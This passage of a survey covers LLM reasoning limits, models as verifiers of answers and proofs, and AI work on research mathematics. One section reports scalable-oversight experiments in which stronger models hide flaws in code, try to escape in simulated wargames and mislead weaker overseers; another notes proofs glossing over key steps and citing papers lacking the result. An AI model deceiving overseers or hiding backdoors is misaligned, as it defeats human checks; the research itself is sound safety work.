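Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The River Crossing results were very different when they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three,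 where very few sequences of moves work, so size alone was a poor guide to difficulty, as it was with logic formulas.

Both sides were partly right. The models could state the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, as Lawsen's programs show, but they could not reliably carry it out without running code. The program is enough for someone who only wants the puzzle solved. Shojaee and colleagues object that running a program gives no evidence about a model's own reasoning, which is what they wanted to measure.

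### Tests on 2026 models, with and without tools

All the models in the Apple dispute date from 2025 or earlier. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and includes newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once a solution has more moves than a model can track.

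The clearest comparison of newer models with and without tools is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), which uses a different task. A model receives the first terms of a hidden formula made of many terms, along with 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to name the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel their effect. The model only has to find one term, but the calculation gets longer with every known term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

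| Model | Known terms | Correct without tools | Correct when the model could run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sol 5.6 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Sol 5.6 | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

As problems got longer, both models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing without tools, but hardly changed with them. Koplow and colleagues used two smaller models to test whether the benefit came from writing the program or from running it. After a model had solved one step with code, they left the working program in view, switched off the ability to run it and asked for the next step. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. This matches Apple's finding that a written procedure helps a model little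 if the model has to carry out the steps itself.

Newer models are also better at puzzles that require a search. Davis and colleagues report that language models available in April 2026 solved none of 200 hard Sudokus, 200 hard puzzles in a variant called Snowflake Sudoku, and 200 hard mazes. By October, newer models solved the hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time.

### Which difficulty has yielded most

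In controlled tests, newer models have improved most on problems that need more steps of a known kind, and most of that improvement depends on running code. There is less evidence about new combinations of known steps. OMEGA found small, uneven gains, but only in small models, and there is no comparable experiment on the best models of 2026.

In controlled tests, models have done worst on problems that need a new method, but these tests are probably also the most out of date. Koplow and colleagues take reported solutions to open research problems, such as OpenAI's to the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign that models can reason some way beyond their training. At least some of these solutions probably required unfamiliar steps. But they are not controlled tests, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows which methods were in its training data.

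A program can take over a long calculation only if the model can specify exactly what to calculate. The model could do this for the hidden formulas and the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained every rule. Someone who asks a model whether a long report is sound can't supply such rules, so the model has to do much of the work without code.

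## Language models as judges of answers

A language model that acts as a verifier reads a problem and a proposed answer, usually writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to choose between several answers to the same question and to decide which answers to include in the training data for new models. This practice relies on the assumption that models that solve problems well also check answers well.

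A single accuracy score can't show whether a language model judges answers reliably, because the model can err by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to judge 300 short logical proofs, half of which were correct. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 proofs, so it must have rejected at least 141 of the 150 correct ones. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the proofs, so it must have accepted at least 102 of the 150 incorrect ones.

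### Two error rates and a base rate

The true positive rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A user mostly wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. That depends on *t*, *f* and the base rate, *p*, which is the share of all answers given to the verifier that are correct.

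Of all the answers, a share *pt* is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If it judges 1,000 answers and half are correct, it accepts 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers it accepts are correct. Now suppose only 9.3% of the 1,000 answers are correct, a rate taken from research mathematics. The verifier accepts about 84 of the 93 correct answers and about 91 of the 907 wrong ones, so only 48% of the answers it accepts are correct, even though its error rates have not changed.

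| Base rate | Accepted answers that are correct, with both rates at 90% | With a true positive rate of 99% instead | With a true negative rate of 99% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 71% | 96% |
| 9.3% | 48% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% | 48% |

When correct answers are rare, a verifier's performance depends almost entirely on how well it rejects wrong ones. At a base rate of 9.3%, raising the true negative rate to 99% gains about 42 percentage points, compared with about two for raising the true positive rate to 99%.

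Researchers often test verifiers on balanced collections, in which about half of the answers are correct. This is a sensible way to measure how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, but the resulting accuracy poorly predicts accuracy on hard problems, where most answers are wrong and people have the most reason to want a verifier.

### Why more attempts don't make an accepted answer more reliable

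When correct answers are rare, asking the generator repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer makes it more likely that the user gets one, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. In the 9.3% example, the verifier accepts about 17% of answers, so it accepts at least one of ten attempts 85% of the time and at least one of 25 attempts 99% of the time. The first answer it accepts has a 48% chance of being correct, whichever attempt produced it.

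Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when a verifier accepts some wrong answers, this limits the accuracy of resampling, however much computing power is available. They tested resampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the tests supplied with each task as the verifier, then a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. In one task, which was to return only the positive numbers in a list, an accepted program wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

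Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For some of them, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single untested program from GPT-4o, so they could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

Extra attempts can do harm when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose there are 100 easy problems, on which 90% of attempts are correct, and 100 hard ones, on which 1% are. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. With one attempt at each problem, the user gets 91 correct answers and about 11 wrong ones. Retrying each problem until the verifier accepts an answer gives the user about 108 correct answers and 92 wrong ones. Nearly all the extra attempts go to the hard problems, where most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

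Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, and asked how many attempts are worth making if only accepting a wrong program is penalised. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. If the penalty is large enough, the best number is zero. At lower penalties, the best number was much higher for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

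These models are now old, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any generator whose attempts are independent. A generator that revises its answer in response to objections could in principle do better. The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker comes close to this, so it can make sense to generate thousands of attempts at a formal proof and keep the first one that passes.

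### Harder problems and stronger generators

The most systematic evidence on what changes these two rates comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 15 models on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fourteen were open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other was GPT-4o. Each model acted as both a generator and a verifier. As a generator, it answered every problem 64 times, which showed how good it was at solving them. The average success rate of all 15 models on a problem measured how easy that problem was. As a verifier, each model then judged a sample of answers from every generator without seeing the answer key.

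Harder problems lowered the true positive rate, so verifiers rejected more correct answers. The true negative rate showed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. This weakens the hope that checking is easier than solving, since a verifier that works this way has to solve the problem as well as check the answer.

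Verifiers caught fewer wrong answers when the answers came from stronger models. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake.

A true negative rate of 17% is very low, since it means the verifier accepts 83% of wrong answers. If a generator is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers, then 91% of the accepted answers are correct, about one percentage point more than without the verifier. Accepted answers from a strong generator may still be more reliable than those from a weak one, but that is because the strong generator was right more often to begin with.

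The premise holds fairly well across all the problems combined. Models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, as measured by the average of the two rates. The relationship was almost linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, though, the average levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and better solvers verified little better than mediocre ones. On hard problems about short texts, better solvers were no better at verifying, and the verifiers did worse than chance.

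On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. A smaller generator with a good verifier can therefore come close to a larger one, at least when the smaller one makes the kind of mistake that a verifier can detect.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the small verifier Qwen2.5-7B. The two were about equally useful on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and with strong generators, mostly because neither helped much. In these cases, filtering raised accuracy by about ten points at best.

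All of the problems had definite answers, and newer models are much stronger than the ones tested. The main patterns persisted, though, in further tests with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter model. There is also no obvious reason for them to disappear as models improve, because better verifiers must find the subtler mistakes that better generators make.

### Judging answers from the same model family

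Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the verifier may have missed so many errors partly because it would have made them itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from different families. They treated Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families.

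Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example with both rates at 90%, the gain is 40 percentage points at a base rate of 50% and about 39 points at a base rate of 9.3%. However, 90% of accepted answers are correct in the first case and only about 48% in the second, so a large gain doesn't mean that accepted answers are safe to rely on. Gain does predict fairly well how much repeated sampling will help, which Lu and colleagues confirmed by letting generators try each problem up to ten times.

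Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. Better solvers were no better at improving their own work, and they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose written solutions were similar to their own.

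The comparison between families doesn't hold the generator's strength fixed, so it probably overstates the benefit of using a judge from a different family. Models in the same family as a strong judge tend to be strong too, and strong generators make errors that are harder to catch.

Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. One possible explanation is that these models already check their work while solving, and a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

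Verifiers helped most with Sudoku, logic formulas and school mathematics. They helped less with questions of fact, where a verifier that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging it. They also helped less with matrix multiplication, because the models had no shortcut for checking the result.

Capability is therefore only one consideration in choosing a verifier. A model from another family may catch errors that a larger model from the generator's own family would miss, and on some tasks a cheap verifier does as well as an expensive one. Neither study shows that this holds for open-ended work.

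### Checking proofs line by line

Answers to competition problems are short, and a verifier can often judge them by solving the problem again, whereas a written proof gives it reasoning to inspect. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models on proofs in a very simple formal language, which they described in the prompt. They used a proof checker to determine which proofs were correct. To get full credit for rejecting a proof, a model also had to locate the first error and say what kind it was.

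The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got full credit on 94% of the 300 short proofs and gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 97%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 51%. Accuracy barely depended on length for the ten best models, although few of the proofs had more than 50 lines. It depends more on length when models have to write the solutions themselves. A verifier can check each line using only the rules and what earlier lines have established, so it doesn't have to search for the next step.

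A second collection gave a very different result. It had 50 proofs of between 720 and 987 lines, with nested assumptions. Nine of the proofs contained a single error and the other 41 were correct. The researchers tested only the four strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% of its verdicts correct, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4. A verifier that accepted every proof would have scored 82%, but with a true negative rate of zero.

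The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because errors can compound in checking as they do in solving. Suppose a model wrongly rejects one correct line in a thousand, independently each time. It would accept 97% of correct proofs with 29 lines, the median length in the first collection, but only 43% of correct proofs with 839 lines, the average in the second. The deeper nesting may matter too, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of length.

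Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that better generation doesn't translate into better verification. Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the worst at filling in missing parts of proofs but the best at checking long proofs. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at filling in missing parts but 20 points worse at checking when it had to identify the error. With only 50 proofs, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 13 points, so another sample could easily rank the models differently. Across all 24 models tested on the short proofs, the stronger reasoning models were clearly better at checking.

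The inconsistency of the verdicts is more troubling. GPT-5 objected to a step in one proof and accepted a step with the same flaw in another. Models sometimes wrote a correct proof and then rejected it when asked to check it. They also wrote steps that they could recognise as wrong when shown them in isolation. High scores for both solving and checking therefore don't guarantee that a model applies the same standard in both roles.

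### Getting more out of a verifier

Early attempts to build verifiers for hard problems relied on special training. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes scoring models trained only on the easier levels of the MATH dataset. Their scores still helped pick out good solutions to problems at the harder levels. This was encouraging because people can judge solutions to easy problems reliably even when they can no longer do so for hard ones.

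Picking the best of several answers is easier than judging whether an answer is correct. A scoring model still ranks one answer first when all of them are wrong. The later results on hard problems concern judging correctness, and they are less encouraging. Many developers now use general language models that explain their verdicts, which Zhou and colleagues say have outperformed models that only produce a score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that scoring models also often fail outside the subject they were trained on.

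Kwok and colleagues tried to get better judgements from an ordinary model without training it. They tested this on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. When the model gave each attempt a whole-number score, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. But the model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one down. If it gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the average is 15.4. Using this average preserves a slight preference that a whole-number score would hide.

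The researchers tested the method on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one not. With the finer scores, the verifier preferred the successful attempt 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. Asking for 16 evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%.

That last gain is surprisingly small. If the evaluations were independent and each were right 74.7% of the time, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time. The verifier must have been making mostly the same mistakes each time, because repetition removes random errors but not a consistent misunderstanding.

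When Kwok and colleagues used the verifier to choose between attempts, the chosen attempts succeeded on 86.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A perfect verifier choosing from all the attempts on the public leaderboard could have reached 98.9%. The larger pool of attempts may explain some of the difference, but the difference suggests that models can often produce a correct solution that their verifiers fail to identify.

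Another approach is to break the checking into smaller pieces. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real. This is based on the idea, which Leike also defends, that confirming an alleged error is easier than finding it. As the system examined finer parts of a solution, its true negative rate rose and then levelled off. The second component judges only the errors that the first proposes, so any error the first misses gets through.

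### When the verifier is weaker than the generator

In all of these experiments, the generator was trying to give a good answer. Plans for supervising very capable AI systems have to cover a harder case, in which the generator is stronger than the verifier and may be trying to mislead it. This difference in strength is called the capability gap.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a contest between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that each will win. If the opponent is rated *d* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is

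1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%, and a disadvantage of 400 points gives about 9%.

The model uses a general rating for overall ability and a separate rating for skill in one role in one game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game and its skill stays flat. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it has nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more intelligent in other respects.

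Progress in AI makes this kind of oversight easier if overseers improve faster with general ability than their opponents do, and harder if opponents improve faster. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games and fitted lines relating performance to general ability. In Debate, where two models argue for opposite answers, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, where one model hides a flaw in a program, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did. The stronger opponents were better at producing a flaw that worked, but no better at making it hard to notice.

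A chain of overseers can divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

Whether such a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both have equal general ability. Suppose the gap is 400 points, skill rises one point for each point of general ability, and neither side has an advantage. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than the single step. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds half the time. Two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% overall, but with four steps the overall figure falls to 52%. A chain can therefore help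 only if overseers already have an advantage.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the best achievable success rate for each game at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer is trying to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
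| Mafia | Identify the one player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

At this gap, the overseer's estimated success rate in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Its estimated success rates in the other three games are much lower, and the rates fall further as the gap grows.

These numbers are more informative about the method than about any real system. Engels and colleagues observed single games and calculated the results of chains by assuming that one step doesn't affect the next. The opponents were ordinary models playing a part, and popularity with voters is a rough measure of ability. The researchers acknowledge these limits. Their most useful result is probably that each side's skill grew very differently across the four games, which makes an overseer's success at one kind of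 checking weak evidence about its success at another.

### How a weak verifier can question a strong prover

The Elo model takes the rules of each game as given. Complexity theorists have shown that with the right rules, a weak verifier can check a prover of unlimited ability. In an interactive proof, the prover tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true by answering a series of questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties an interactive proof needs. Completeness means that a capable prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however capable, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

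One example involves two networks of points and links, which count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. To show that they are the same, a prover only has to supply the renaming. It is much less clear how to show that they are different, because nobody knows of a kind of short, quickly checked evidence that works for every pair of different networks.

The verifier can get around this problem by asking questions. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it picked. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A prover that falsely claims the networks are different has a one in two chance of answering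 one question correctly, and a less than one in a million chance of answering 20 correctly.

The verifier in this example only has to shuffle names and compare the prover's answer with its own secret choice. It never has to work out whether the networks match. Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if answering it might take an enormous amount of time.

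Repeated questions push *f* towards zero no matter how strong the prover is, because each question depends on a new random choice that the prover can't see. By contrast, the language models' true negative rates fell as the generators got stronger, and repeated evaluations helped only a little. Using a language model to judge the same answer 16 times doesn't create a new test of that answer.

The difficulty shifts to the prover, which must find the right answer and also convince the verifier. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks from 15 families of problems, in which an AI agent has to convince a program under fixed rules. They tested ten models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 tasks over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, Sol averaged 21 and Terra about nine.

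Models sometimes failed a task despite having the right method for proving the claim. In one set of runs on the 40 tasks, Shu and colleagues found this in eight of Sol's failures and seven of Terra's. Mistakes in following the rules or using the tools were common. A verifier of this kind will rarely accept a false claim, but it will reject many true ones until provers get better at presenting their case.

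The verifier was an ordinary program in all 100 tasks. A weak language model asking its own questions wouldn't have the same guarantee of soundness, because soundness depends on carrying out an exact procedure. That procedure needs an exact claim, which an open-ended task doesn't supply.

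## Solving and grading proofs in research mathematics

Mathematical claims are exact, but mathematicians write most proofs in prose, so someone has to read them to check whether they are right. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether skill at benchmark problems carries over to harder ones, and whether models that are good at solving problems are also good at checking proofs. Language models first became good at contest problems, which have short solutions that the examiners already know. More recently, mathematicians have tested them on current research problems, and other researchers have tested how well models grade the resulting proofs.

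### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own work. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question already had a proof of about five pages or less, which its author had never posted online or presented in public, so a model couldn't have seen it in training or found it by searching. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The group tried about 20 questions on the models of the time and kept only those for which no model found an existing answer.

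Anyone could attempt the ten questions, and nobody graded the attempts formally. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much of the work an AI system had done alone. The results were mixed, according to Scientific American, and AI companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they chose ten problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The contributors had also given their problems to several public models with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten.

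Two or three referees read each AI solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. A gap was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix. The first two ratings counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

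The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls one or more models many times). One model writes a proof and another criticises it, until a critic that hasn't seen the earlier drafts accepts it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports six solved problems, while First Proof's later figures imply seven. Technical errors stopped the system from submitting anything on one problem. Of the other nine, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four with a single query each, at about $12 per problem, compared with about $350 for ProofCouncil.

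Systems did best when a problem resembled a published result. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, which is made by joining the ends with a half-twist. For one problem, he wrote a variant of this theorem, worded so that nobody could simply apply the original. Three systems solved it, all by translating his earlier proof into the new setting, and some of them copied his labels without crediting him. On a problem about random processes, however, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

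For the October round, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages. Each system had one attempt, 24 hours and no human help. The scores appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Models it calls | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
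| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, with a single prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. First Proof (2026) reports that every solution from Humanize contained major errors, and that reviewers thought the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one of the five systems.

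A harness can help a lot or not at all. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but it cost $1,888 instead of $36. MerLean, which also calls GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer.

Ten problems are too few to rank the leaders. If they were a random sample from a larger collection, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%, and a score of nine with a rate from 56% to nearly 100%. A score of zero would be compatible with a rate of at most 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain the open-weight system's deficit.

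### Negative marks for wrong proofs

In October, the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and an unanswered problem scored zero. First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered rather than submit a wrong proof.

A wrong proof is worse than no proof, because a specialist has to read it to find the error. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the June solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones. Some justified a key claim only with "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result.

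Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and submitting nothing scores 0. A system whose proof is correct with probability *p* can expect to score *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 by submitting it, so it should submit only if *p* is above one half. If wrong proofs scored 0, it should always submit. If they scored −3, it should submit only if *p* is above three quarters.

This scheme rewards a system for judging its own work well, which is a different skill from solving problems. Siege withheld its answers to five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra submitted answers to all ten and got seven right. Withholding answers didn't make Siege's submissions more reliable than Astra's, although the numbers are small and the underlying models differ. The scores also don't show how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

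### OpenAI's 372 problems

The First Proof problems were new to the models, but mathematicians had already solved them. On 6 October 2026, a week before the organisers published their results, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

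OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them (9.3%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is just under 6% of those posed. For another 27% of the 372, it proved special cases, which settle a question for only some of the objects it asks about.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. But four days is a short time to read 722 papers, so the early count of errors is a minimum. Some of the proofs come with Lean code, which makes them much easier to check.

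The 4,000 may be the most useful number in the release. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of the same model, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, readers could not tell whether the model had solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of a thousand.

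Leech and colleagues also note that 9.3% is well below the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. A different mix of problems could explain the whole gap, so it doesn't show that the model got worse. For example, a model might solve half of all moderately hard open problems and 1% of the famous ones. It would then solve 45% of a list on which 90% of the problems are moderately hard and the rest are famous, but only 9.3% of a list on which 17% are moderately hard.

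### How the choice of problems moves the rate

Two systems have attempted both problems with known proofs and open problems. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, while preparing ProofCouncil for the June round. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős.

| Problems | Known beforehand | System | Solved |
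|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June | A proof of at most 8 pages | ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 |
| Researchers' open problems | No proof | ProofCouncil | 5 of the 21 that researchers reviewed |
| First Proof, October | A proof of at most 12 pages | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| Erdős conjectures | No proof | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | 2 of 68 |

A problem with a known short proof is easier in at least one respect, because present methods are enough to solve it, whereas an open problem might need a hundred-page proof or a theory that doesn't exist yet. Most of ProofCouncil's other answers to the researchers' problems still had some value. Two may be complete solutions, and eight contained useful partial progress.

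The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra had $300 and 72 hours for each Erdős conjecture. It disproved a third conjecture, but the attempt cost $405, so *FrontierMath Erdős* excludes it from the score. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

Selection can also lower a rate. The June organisers chose problems that several public models had failed to solve in 30 minutes, which removed the easiest cases, and the page limit removed the hardest. The score therefore applies to the range of difficulty the organisers set, not to research mathematics as a whole. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures drawn at random, which stops anyone from picking favourable cases, but its rate still applies only to the kind of conjecture in the pool.

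Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, object to placing all these results on one scale because they regard benchmark accuracy and solving an open problem as different achievements that need different evidence. An open problem raises questions that a contest doesn't, such as whether the result is new and whether the proof addresses the intended problem. ProofCouncil, for example, correctly solved easier versions of two of the researchers' problems rather than the ones they meant. First Proof also leaves out much of research, since the organisers supplied precise questions and did not ask systems to choose problems or develop theories.

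### Grading Olympiad proofs

Like any verifier, a model that grades proofs can accept a flawed proof or reject a correct one. Few studies of proof grading report how often the model accepts flawed proofs, and those that do measure slightly different things.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They removed justifications or misapplied lemmas so that each solution deserved a particular mark from 0 to 7. Human experts and a range of language models then graded the resulting 48 solutions.

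The study's main measure of agreement compares the average squared difference between two graders' marks with the average expected if their marks were paired at random. If the actual average is a quarter of the random one, agreement is 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives about 0. Because the differences are squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

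Two human experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without them. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that grading without these materials is harder because the model has to work out a correct solution as well as grade the attempt, and many of the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments failed for the same reason.

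These graders gave marks instead of accepting or rejecting proofs, so their bias is the closest thing to a false acceptance rate. Even with the reference solution, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict. The human experts showed almost no bias relative to each other.

A different procedure improved the results without changing the models. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model first writes the best case for awarding it. It then repeatedly rates how fair these cases are, and rates the most promising marks more often. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its bias fell to 0.34 points. But the procedure relies on a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new theorem.

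IMO-GradingBench is an earlier collection of graded proofs for problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy, according to a result by Luong and colleagues cited in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a model that solves problems well may not grade proofs reliably. Whether 50% beats guessing depends on the number of possible grades. The figure also combines marks that are too high with marks that are too low, so it doesn't show how many flawed proofs the model accepted.

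### Splitting a proof into parts that a model can check

Barkallah and colleagues tried to make prose proofs easier to grade. Their method, pseudo-formalisation, borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. It has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them.
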